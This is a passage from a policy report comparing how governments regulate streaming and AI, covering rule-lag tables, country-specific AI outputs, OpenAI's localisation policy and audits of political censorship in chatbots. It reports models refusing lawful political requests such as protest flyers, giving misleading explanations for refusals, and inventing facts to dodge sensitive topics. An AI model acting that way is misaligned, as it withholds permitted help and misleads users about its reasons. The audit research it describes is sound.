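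A hosted open-weight model is not much harder to regulate than an ordinary chatbot, except that there may be many hosts, some of them small and foreign. Models that people run themselves are harder to regulate. They are more likely to produce pictures than long conversations, because image generators tend to be smaller and many run on a good gaming computer. So the abuse that led Indonesia to block Grok is among the easiest for a person to commit with no company involved. The picture can be controlled only if that person shares it, because a social network can then remove it. A content regulator is unlikely to learn of a picture that never leaves the machine.

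### Evidence that would settle the question

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much AI use happens entirely on people's own machines. Download counts are a bad substitute, since one person may download a model ten times and another may download it once and never open it. Researchers could survey representative samples in several countries about which AI tools people use and where those tools run. They would have to ask separately about pictures, because local use could be a tiny share of AI use overall but a large share of the use that produces sexual fakes. Police forces may hold better evidence on the worst material, as investigators often learn which program a suspect used.

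No one has properly measured how a national block affects use of a hosted service. Researchers would need to know how many people in the country used the service before, during and after the block, and how many of those who stopped switched to a rival that follows local rules, switched to one that ignores them, or used no replacement. If a block like Indonesia's removed most use, and few of the people who left moved to services without safeguards, Goldsmith and Wu's account would hold for AI. If most of the lost use reappeared within weeks on services without safeguards, blocking would protect few people and might even make matters worse for some.

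The age-check results fall between these, and the Italian results are closer to quick evasion by skilled users. None of these cases involves a large AI company permanently leaving a country because it isn't worth the trouble. X gave way within days, and OpenAI returned to Italy after a month. Public demand for a service may limit a government's power more than any border does, and a permanent withdrawal from a middle-sized market would show how a government responds when its citizens want the service back.

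## How long rules take to follow a new channel

Even if a government can make a foreign company obey its rules, they may come too late to matter much. Sceptics expect this to happen with AI in particular, because companies replace their models every few months while a statute can take years. They can point to Netflix, which will have operated in Britain for almost sixteen years when Ofcom's new code first applies to it.

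### Where to start and stop counting

Rule lag is the time from a new channel's arrival in a country to the first binding rules on its content. For streaming, this report counts from the day Netflix opened in each country. Canada was its first foreign market, according to Netflix's announcement. Engadget's *Netflix officially announces UK, Ireland launch* (2012) reprints the press release for Britain, and MacRumors (2015) reported the Australian opening. The Next Web's *Netflix officially arrives in India, Russia, Vietnam and more* (2016) lists India and Turkey among 130 countries added on a single day. For AI, the count starts in every country on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

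A lag can end on the day a law or executive rule became official, or on the later day when companies first had to obey it. Lags are in years, and "open" marks rules that companies do not yet have to obey.

| Channel and place | Arrival | Law or rules official | Lag | Rules bind | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, Turkey | 6 January 2016 | March 2018 | 2.2 | August 2019 | 3.6 |
| Streaming, India | 6 January 2016 | February 2021 | 5.1 | February 2021 | 5.1 |
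| Streaming, Australia | 24 March 2015 | 4 December 2025 | 10.7 | 1 January 2026 | 10.8 |
| Streaming, Britain | 9 January 2012 | 24 May 2024 | 12.4 | Open; planned for late 2027 | about 15.9 |
| Streaming, Canada | 22 September 2010 | 27 April 2023 | 12.6 | Open; court has suspended payments | 16.2 so far |
| AI, China | 30 November 2022 | July 2023 | 0.6 | 15 August 2023 | 0.7 |
| AI, South Korea | 30 November 2022 | 21 January 2025 | 2.1 | 22 January 2026 | 3.1 |
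| AI, India | 30 November 2022 | 10 February 2026 | 3.2 | 20 February 2026 | 3.2 |
| AI, European Union | 30 November 2022 | 13 June 2024 | 1.5 | 2 August 2026 | 3.7 |
| AI, Britain | 30 November 2022 | April 2026 | 3.4 | Open; regulations due in 2027 | at least 4.2 |

The order of the jurisdictions depends on whether the count ends when a rule is enacted or when it takes effect. South Korea enacted its AI law more than a year before India issued its rules on synthetic content, but the two took effect within a month of each other. The EU enacted its law before either country, but its transparency duties began to apply after both. Britain's AI entry is also generous, because the 2026 Act only lets ministers write rules. Some British chatbots were already covered by the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties, which took effect in March 2025.

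The length of the lag depends even more on which rule one counts. Australian law has required the classification of films before sale or distribution since the 1990s, and Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) records that Netflix submitted its own productions to the Classification Board from its launch. Australia therefore had no lag on age ratings. The 10.7 years in the table are for the rule on spending on Australian programmes. Britain, similarly, had rules for its own on-demand services two years before Netflix opened there. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* discusses what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", the habit of assuming that technology moves ahead while law tries to catch up. The Australian case is a good reason to be wary of that assumption.

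### Canada, Australia and South Korea

Canada passed its streaming law a year before Britain did but has made less progress in applying it. The Online Streaming Act gave the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), clear power over online services. The disputed part concerns funding for Canadian programmes rather than harmful content, so it is a content rule only in a loose sense. In 2024 the CRTC ordered the larger services to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue. For video services, 2% was to go to the Canada Media Fund, 1.5% to local news, and the rest to Indigenous and independent production (Geist (2026), *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*).

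Netflix, Amazon, Apple and others went to the Federal Court of Appeal, which suspended the payments. Legree (2026) reports in *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* that several companies paid the first instalment anyway, but that the funds expected no new money by the 31 August 2026 deadline. The court had still not ruled on the case itself.

The CRTC raised the figure to 15% in May 2026, and on 3 June the government told it to back down. The American ambassador had called for the policy to be withdrawn, but Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at what the policy would cost Canadians (Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*). The government promised C$600 million of public money instead. Geist points out that it divided the money much as the CRTC would have,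 but in larger amounts. The Canada Media Fund gets C$213.4 million, compared with about C$56 million expected from the streamers.

In November the culture minister, Marc Miller, still said services would have to meet "strict minimums" for their own investment in Canadian content, according to CP24's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026). Those minimums depend on a directive the government had not issued.

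Australia's law is also about local programmes, but it is in force. According to Office for the Arts guidance, a service with at least a million Australian subscribers must spend 10% of its programme budget for Australia, or 7.5% of its Australian revenue, on new local drama, documentary, children's, arts and educational programmes. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) oversees this. Its *Voluntary reports from SVOD providers about their Australian content* lists eight services for 2026, and the first compliance reports are due on 15 February 2027.

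Even a binding rule can take years to lead to a penalty. The Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Australian Content Requirement for Subscription Video On Demand (Streaming)* (2025) lets a service carry an unmet requirement forward for two years before it risks a penalty. A company that spent nothing on Australian content in 2026 would therefore probably face no penalty before 2029, although the penalty could then reach ten times what it should have spent.

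South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI and to label what it produces, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so here too companies could be bound by the rules for some time before they faced much risk of a penalty.

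### Did AI rules come faster?

The median lag to an official law or rule is 10.7 years for streaming and 2.1 years for AI. Measured to the day the rules become binding, the medians are 10.8 and 3.2 years. The open cases are the longest in each group, so they do not affect these medians.

These figures make the lag for AI look short partly because ChatGPT is only four years old, while Netflix has been available for up to sixteen years. A fairer comparison is four years after each service arrived. By then, one of the five governments compared on streaming, Turkey's, had binding rules, while four of the five compared on AI did. The difference is still large, though I would not put much weight on its exact size.

 

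Only India and Britain appear in both halves of the table. India was somewhat quicker with AI. Britain looks far quicker with AI too, but European law stopped it from imposing its own code on Netflix until the end of 2020. Parliament passed the Media Act 3.4 years after that, and it also took 3.4 years to pass the AI power after ChatGPT's release.

The start date for AI is also debatable. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and China issued its rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters media) a few days before ChatGPT's release. India's rules exclude text and target realistic fakes, which people were making by late 2017. Measured from then, India's AI lag is about 8.2 years, longer than its streaming lag.

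### Why governments moved sooner

All five governments that regulated AI had existing laws or draft legislation to build on. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that draft already included duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes. South Korean legislators had AI bills before them by 2021. China's regulators relied on existing internet and data laws, which Chesterman (2023) notes followed principles also accepted in Europe. India amended its IT Rules, as Freshfields describes, and Britain chose to widen the Online Safety Act. By contrast, Britain, Canada and Australia each needed a new statute for streaming. Existing powers therefore seem to explain more of the speed than anything about AI itself, although Turkey shows that a legislature can also move quickly when it wants to.

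Scandal explains less of the timing. The Grok affair did hurry Britain, which passed a new Act about four months after the first reports. But the duties themselves must wait for regulations in 2027, so the scandal sped up only the law that gives the power to impose them. In South Korea, the legislature responded to a 2024 outcry over fake sexual images of students by criminalising, within weeks, the possession or watching of such images. The AI Basic Act, which had been under discussion for years, followed separately.

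Australia had no comparable shock over streaming. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Australian screen content requirements for subscription video on demand services* (2025) cites election promises and the lack of any guarantee that services would keep investing. Film and television unions and producers had campaigned for the rules since September 2017, according to Make it Australian's *The Australian screen industry welcomes the passage of streaming regulation* (2025).

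### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980) gave the best-known account of why regulation is hard to time. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows its social effects well enough to say what needs controlling. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it is difficult and expensive. Chesterman applies this to AI and concludes that the question is "not whether to regulate, but when".

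Canada's experience seems to show that delay makes streaming harder to regulate. After more than twelve years, the streaming companies were large enough to fight in court and had the American government's support. Turkey acted within four years, and Netflix took out a licence. But Canada's difficulty may have more to do with its dependence on trade with the United States than with delay, since Australia waited almost as long and still passed its law.

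The EU's experience fits the first half of the dilemma. Legislators enacted the AI Act in 2024 without a specific ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes, and had to add one two years later. But they could fill the gap, which suggests that acting early has smaller drawbacks than the dilemma implies.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, also finds the dilemma less disabling than its starkest version suggests. Societies have managed new technologies well when the harms occur in familiar ways, but regulators have struggled more when the danger depends on how people respond, or when a technology is diffuse and hard to define. The article is mostly about pollution and industrial safety, but the distinction also applies to AI outputs. A fake nude causes a familiar injury by a new method, so regulators have little reason to wait for more knowledge before banning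 it. It is much less clear how months of conversation with a companion chatbot affect a lonely teenager.

Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to predict better. Australia did something similar with age ratings. In 2016 the government let Netflix rate its own catalogue with an automated tool on a trial basis. Officials audited 119 titles while Netflix adjusted the tool, then audited a random sample of 127 more and found 93% of its decisions broadly consistent with the Classification Board's. The Board could replace any rating it disagreed with, so the government kept control while it learned how the tool performed.

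### Threats before rules

An agency can also act without making a rule. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends informal warnings when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, but finds them hard to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014) objects that American agencies often use informal statements to avoid review, and calls the kind Wu defends "completely unenforceable".

In March 2024 India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing under-tested AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. The ministry corrected a poor decision far faster than it could have amended a statute, but it had also announced a licensing requirement for AI with no consultation.

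Canada's experience with streaming fits Wu's argument less well. In 1999 the CRTC exempted programmes sent over the internet from its rules. In 2014 it ordered Netflix to hand over confidential business figures, and its chairman said it might withdraw the exemption. Netflix refused to provide the figures. The CRTC struck the company's testimony from the record but left the exemption in place for another nine years.

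Cortez (2014) warns in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* that agencies that begin tentatively tend to stay that way, and that it usually takes a tragedy or a large failure to move them. His main example is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose informal approach to computerised medical devices became outdated as computers changed completely. He prefers the Federal Communications Commission's early approach to the internet, in which the agency began with threats and soon turned them into binding rules. Cortez would allow threats only as a short first step.

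Britain's record on AI matches Cortez's account, because Ofcom explained in 2024 how the law applied to chatbots but the gap in the law remained until the Grok crisis. Australia's record on streaming doesn't match it, because services there reported their local spending voluntarily from 2020 and binding rules followed five years later without a crisis. The ten cases can't really test his account, though, because they include only governments that made rules. Regulators that never go beyond guidance have no end date, so they aren't in the table.

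### Is it better to wait?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that calls itself "a defense of doing less", argues for patience. It argues that forecasts about technology are unreliable, that early statutes invite biased enforcement and industry capture, and that judges can adapt general law case by case. Waiting can improve a rule. Ofcom had years of experience with on-demand services before it drafted its code for the large ones, and it dropped the nine o'clock watershed because that rule made no sense for them. The argument's weak point is its reliance on courts, because a case can settle without producing a rule, as the American suit over a teenager's suicide did.

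The case against waiting is that habits form in the meantime. The streaming researcher Alexa Scarlata, quoted in RMIT's *10 Years of Netflix in Australia*, called Australia's reform process "convoluted and inefficient" and said the delay had devastated important local genres. However, *Streaming investment in Australian content surges 40% ahead of quotas* (Lee, 2025) reports that five services increased their investment by 40% to A$1.1 billion in 2024–25, before any quota applied. Only A$414 million of that went to Australian content, and the rest went to programmes classed as "Australian-related". Companies that expect a quota also have a reason to start spending early.

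Officials can put pressure on a new channel before any rules cover it. They can telephone, write letters or hint, and a company unsure of the law may remove more than a published rule would have required. *Santosh* may have disappeared from Indian streaming in this way, though India already had a code by then, so a binding rule is no guarantee against such pressure.

### What would settle it

The table covers eight governments, all of which acted. The United States, where Netflix began streaming in 2007, still has no content code for streaming, and most countries probably have no binding rules for AI outputs. Including them would lengthen both medians by an unknown amount. A proper study would list every country where the services operate, treat those without rules as unfinished cases, and compare countries at the same number of years after the services arrived. It would also follow one harm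 at a time, such as sexual fakes or children's access to pornography, because Australia's lag is either zero or almost eleven years depending on which rule is counted.

To judge whether the speed of regulation matters, researchers would need to know whether harm fell sooner in places that acted early, and how often early rules had to be rewritten. Britain will soon offer a test. The government has said, in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, that it will lay its regulations in 2027, when chatbots will have been in wide use for more than four years. Collingridge's warning about late control will look overstated for AI if providers accept the new duties with little resistance, but four years may have been too long to wait if they respond as the streaming companies did in Canada.

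## Whether AI outputs will differ from country to country

Even rules that arrive in time can differ from country to country. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", Britain is planning duties that cover only illegal content, and American agencies can do little about lawful speech. A company that wants users in many countries has to decide whether to offer the same product in all of them.

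One prediction is that the strictest large market will set the terms for AI outputs everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". When the European Union adopts a strict rule, companies often follow it worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several. Bradford thinks this happens only if the market is too big to abandon and the regulator is willing and able to enforce a strict rule. The rule must also protect consumers, who are unlikely to move elsewhere to avoid it, and the company must be unable to make separate versions cheaply.

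The opposing prediction is that AI outputs will differ by country, as streaming catalogues do. Streaming doesn't meet Bradford's last condition, because Netflix could remove one episode of *Patriot Act* in Saudi Arabia and leave it up everywhere else. Saudi law therefore had no effect on viewers in France.

It is less clear whether a company can vary an AI model by country so cheaply. X's response to the Grok scandal combined a restriction for users everywhere with another that applies only where the pictures are illegal.

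Whether AI outputs differ from country to country will probably depend on the rule. A provider that has built an invisible watermark for the European Union has little reason to switch it off in Brazil, because the mark doesn't restrict what users can ask for. Safeguards against sexual fakes may also spread, since few companies want to advertise that they lack them in some countries. But a company has good reason to confine a ban on mocking a king to one country if it can, because applying it worldwide would annoy users in every country without such a law.

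### Four ways to vary an answer

A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The provider can apply it only to users whose internet address or account is in a given country. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sending 646 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek-R1, China's best-known model, through the company's own developer interface. A filter blocked some of them and returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". Filters are quick to change but crude, and one that blocks a slogan may also block a history lesson about it.

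A provider can also instruct the model to avoid a subject with users in one country. The model receives this instruction before the conversation starts, and the user normally doesn't see it. Adding one takes almost no work, but models don't follow instructions perfectly, and users sometimes persuade them to ignore one.

Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI adjusts a finished model for a local market because retraining one from scratch would cost too much, Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. The adjustment may need little material. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The adjusted model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly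 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy. Llama 2 is small and old, so larger, newer models may respond differently. A company would also have to repeat the training for each new model and run the local version separately.

Finally, a provider can withdraw a feature or the whole service. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, business customers who want OpenAI's models to run inside the United Arab Emirates can use only GPT-5.2, without image generation. Nothing suggests that content rules are the reason, but such differences make it harder to tell whether a feature is missing because of a government's wishes or a shortage of suitable servers.

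| Method | Cost to the provider | What a user notices | Does it travel with a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one film from one catalogue | Almost none | The title is missing | Not applicable |
| Filter | Low | An error or a blocked reply | No |
| Added instruction | Almost none | A refusal or a change of subject, or nothing | No |
| Further training | Moderate, and repeated for each model | Often nothing | Yes |
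| Withdrawal | Lost customers | The service or feature is missing | No |

The last column follows the distinction in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) between limits in the provider's own service, which apply only to that service, and limits in a model's trained parameters, which are copied along with the model.

None of these methods is as exact as removing a film. An official who orders Netflix to remove a film can check the result in a minute. Checking that a chatbot obeys an order not to insult the president is harder, because the official has to think of every way to phrase an insult. The chatbot's answers also vary, so a single test proves little.

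### OpenAI's policy on local versions

OpenAI has promised to limit how far it adapts its models. In May 2025 it launched "OpenAI for Countries", which offers governments help with data centres and a ChatGPT customised for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). It aimed for ten national or regional projects in the first phase. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 6 February 2026, explains what "customised" may mean.

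Under the policy, a local version may use the country's language and accent, reflect its culture and follow its laws. A version for students in Estonia, which OpenAI was already piloting, uses the Estonian curriculum. In every deployment, OpenAI will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode their part in civic life. In products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI is legally required to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added.

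OpenAI promises to tell a person when it omits something, while Netflix only publishes a list of removed titles once a year.

The promise has a large exception, though. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says localisation must not override its more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government with a broad enough speech law can therefore have facts removed, leaving the notice as the user's only protection. The promises about facts and notices also cover only what OpenAI itself offers to consumers, so they would not clearly protect someone using a chatbot that a ministry or a telephone company had built on OpenAI's models. The policy does not promise a public count of omissions either, so outsiders could learn of them only by collecting users' reports.

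### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Semafor reported a project that could test it. According to Albergotti, OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions, and one person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped its political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would stay available and would show a notice when it withheld an answer because of Emirati law.

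Having a model take a political line goes further than having it leave out criticism of a ruler, because a model that leaves out such criticism can still be neutral about everything else. If ChatGPT took a political line with consumers, it would break the rule on the balance of facts unless Emirati law required it, and even then OpenAI would have to disclose what it had added. A version that only civil servants use might escape that rule. But the claim about a political line comes from one unnamed person describing what a customer hoped for, and the parties were still working out the details.

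The cooperation then expanded into government services and investment. A senior official told *The National* that Abu Dhabi's partnership with OpenAI had begun early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a set of agreements the two sides signed on 2 November 2026. Under one, OpenAI's models, running on computers inside the country, help officials check permit applications against the rules, starting with food imports. Another covers investment analysis for the state fund Mubadala. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

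There seems to be no public confirmation that OpenAI ever delivered a model with a political line, and a permit checker doesn't need one. Schools are a better place to look for such a model, because pupils ask about history and government, and because a product supplied through Inception42 may not count as one OpenAI offers directly to consumers.

### Chinese models on questions about China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to a hundred separate conversations each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

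The study also tested whether something other than regulation explained the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training data caused it, the same model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap with American models. That gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the theory that regulation causes refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and the study can't separate the two explanations. By November 2025, 611 services had completed China's compulsory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

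Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the subject more neatly. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same petition concerned Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Of the ten models tested, the Chinese ones were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them complain, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media behave similarly.

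The wider comparison is less reliable. Chinese models appeared to be more cautious about politics in particular, by 18 percentage points relative to other harmful requests, but with so few models a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made it disappear. The place-name result doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each model with itself.

### American models on other countries' rulers

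Restrictions also appear in models whose makers are under no such law. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and is financed by a trust that Meta funded, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It sent each model seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, repeated each request five times, and received 13,524 usable responses. Five of the places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia, where they were all legal.

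When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused an average of 14% of the time for the freer places and 34% for the less free ones, though the rates varied widely.

| Model | Developer | Open-weight | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | No | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Yes | 7% | 35% |
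| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | No | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | No | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | No | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | No | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on about 200 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not break Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although neither the testers nor the computers running the model were in Thailand.

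This looks like an accidental Brussels effect for censorship. The table shows that it is avoidable, since Google sold one model that refused 30% of these requests and another that refused none. The Board could not establish a cause, but suggests some mixture of training data and companies' own caution. Taiwan has no law of this kind, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about it, against 47.5% for the other freer places. Some models may therefore have learned which subjects are sensitive rather than which speech is illegal. The Board's figures for Taiwan need some care, because the rows for Google's and DeepSeek's models seem to be swapped. They match the overall rates only if they are switched back.

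Answers also vary with the language of the question. In the *Nature* study, raters compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Claude Sonnet. Across 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This can happen without a regulator ordering it. If state media supply much of the text in a language, a model trained on that text will absorb some of their view, and a Chinese speaker in Toronto gets the same answers as one in Shanghai.

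### When an open-weight model runs abroad

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so the Board could run them on American companies' servers, mainly in the United States, with those companies' content filters switched off. The models still favoured China. When the Board asked for a plain yes or no on whether Chinese leaders and institutions did a good job or deserved support or protest, DeepSeek-V3 took the favourable side in all 60 answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56. R1 did so in only 2% of its answers about Turkey, so it did not favour every government.

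The error messages that people saw on DeepSeek's own service come from the company's filter, so they don't appear when someone runs a copy of the model elsewhere. The copy does keep the model's preferences, which are in its parameters. However, the two DeepSeek models refused requests for flyers and limericks about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did, so avoiding Chinese models isn't enough to keep foreign censorship out of software.

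Users can sometimes remove behavior they dislike from an open-weight model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Such retraining takes skill and money, and most people who use a product built on an open-weight model won't know which model it contains.

### Why an omission is hard to see

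Restrictions on chatbot answers are harder to observe than the removal of films or posts. Viewers who search for *Satluj* on ZEE5 can tell that it is gone, and researchers can count the gaps that deleted posts leave, as Liu and colleagues point out. But only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, and nobody has a list of the answers it would have given.

Often a model doesn't refuse to answer. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models sometimes questioned the premise, left out the main point or invented something. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. People who don't already know who Liu was have no reason to doubt this. An invented answer may also be an ordinary mistake, which makes deliberate suppression easy to deny.

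A model's explanation doesn't help much in finding out why it refused a request. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it makes no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it did make such material about Trump. The Board warns that these explanations don't reliably show why a model behaved as it did. Refusals can also have legitimate reasons, such as concern for a protester's safety, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers lack a systematic way to tell these refusals from political censorship.

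Omissions are easier to study in chatbots than in streaming services, because anyone can put the same question to a model a thousand times, while nobody outside a streaming company can learn which films it quietly chose not to buy. The *DeepSeek* audit also compared the model's written-out reasoning with its final answer to look for what the answer had dropped. Hidden omissions are therefore hard for users to notice but fairly easy for researchers to find, provided they know what to ask and can ask it from the right place.

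### Trade pressure

The United States has tried to discourage other governments from making content rules. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that tax or fine American technology companies, and to examine whether European or British rules push those companies to restrict speech. That August the European Union and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the European Commission said its digital laws were not up for negotiation. After the EU fined X €120 million in December, Trump's trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with the EU's platform law, from entering the country.

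American trade pressure has had mixed results. Canada told its regulator to retreat on streaming payments after American objections, but the EU kept its platform law and in July 2026 added its ban on tools that make sexual fakes. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 and blocked Grok less than three months later. Based on these few cases, trade threats seem to work better against rules that cost American companies money than against rules on sexual abuse, which American officials would find awkward to oppose in public.

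Washington also presses the companies themselves. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government. He was particularly concerned that a company might simplify its work by applying one foreign standard everywhere, which is how the Brussels effect works. The easiest way to obey both the FTC and a foreign regulator is to apply the foreign rule only in the foreign country. American policy therefore discourages other countries from having different rules, but pushes companies to build separate versions wherever such rules survive.

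Trade pressure is also weakest in the countries that restrict speech most. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so American officials have no access there to protect. In the Emirates, the American government supports the deal, since OpenAI says it coordinates its national partnerships with Washington.

### Testing from inside each country

The published tests changed the language of the question or the country it was about. No large test seems to have kept the question fixed and changed the user's location, which matters most to the two predictions. The Oversight Board sent all its questions from Australia. Both the Board and Pan and Xu also used developer interfaces, which can behave differently from phone apps.

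A better test would use ordinary accounts in perhaps twenty countries and ask each chatbot the same questions in English and in the local language. It should include harmless questions, as Pan and Xu did, and invented places, as Liu and colleagues did, to separate political limits from general caution. Researchers would have to repeat it, because a provider can change a filter overnight. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) shows that this is feasible. It repeatedly tested models on material from Wikipedia from July to September 2025 and recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5, so changing the model can affect refusals as much as changing the country.

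Requesting a limerick about the Thai king in both Bangkok and Brisbane would help show whether AI outputs differ by country. If both requests are refused, the strictest law has spread beyond the country that passed it. If the user in Brisbane gets the limerick and the user in Bangkok gets a legal notice, AI outputs vary by country, as streaming catalogues do. If the response depends mainly on whether the request is in Thai, neither prediction is right, and regulators would need to examine training data rather than borders.

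Tests can't show why an answer changed, so companies would also have to disclose what governments ask of them. The Board wants AI companies to publish their responses to government requests at every stage from training to daily operation, to tell users which country's restriction affected an answer, and to describe their approach to business customers who build on the models. Social media companies already publish some figures on government removal requests. OpenAI could provide most of this information by publishing country-by-country totals of the legal notices it has promised to show. Those totals would miss whatever a company left out on its own initiative, as Netflix's lists do, but researchers could compare them with the test results and look first at countries with few notices and many refusals.
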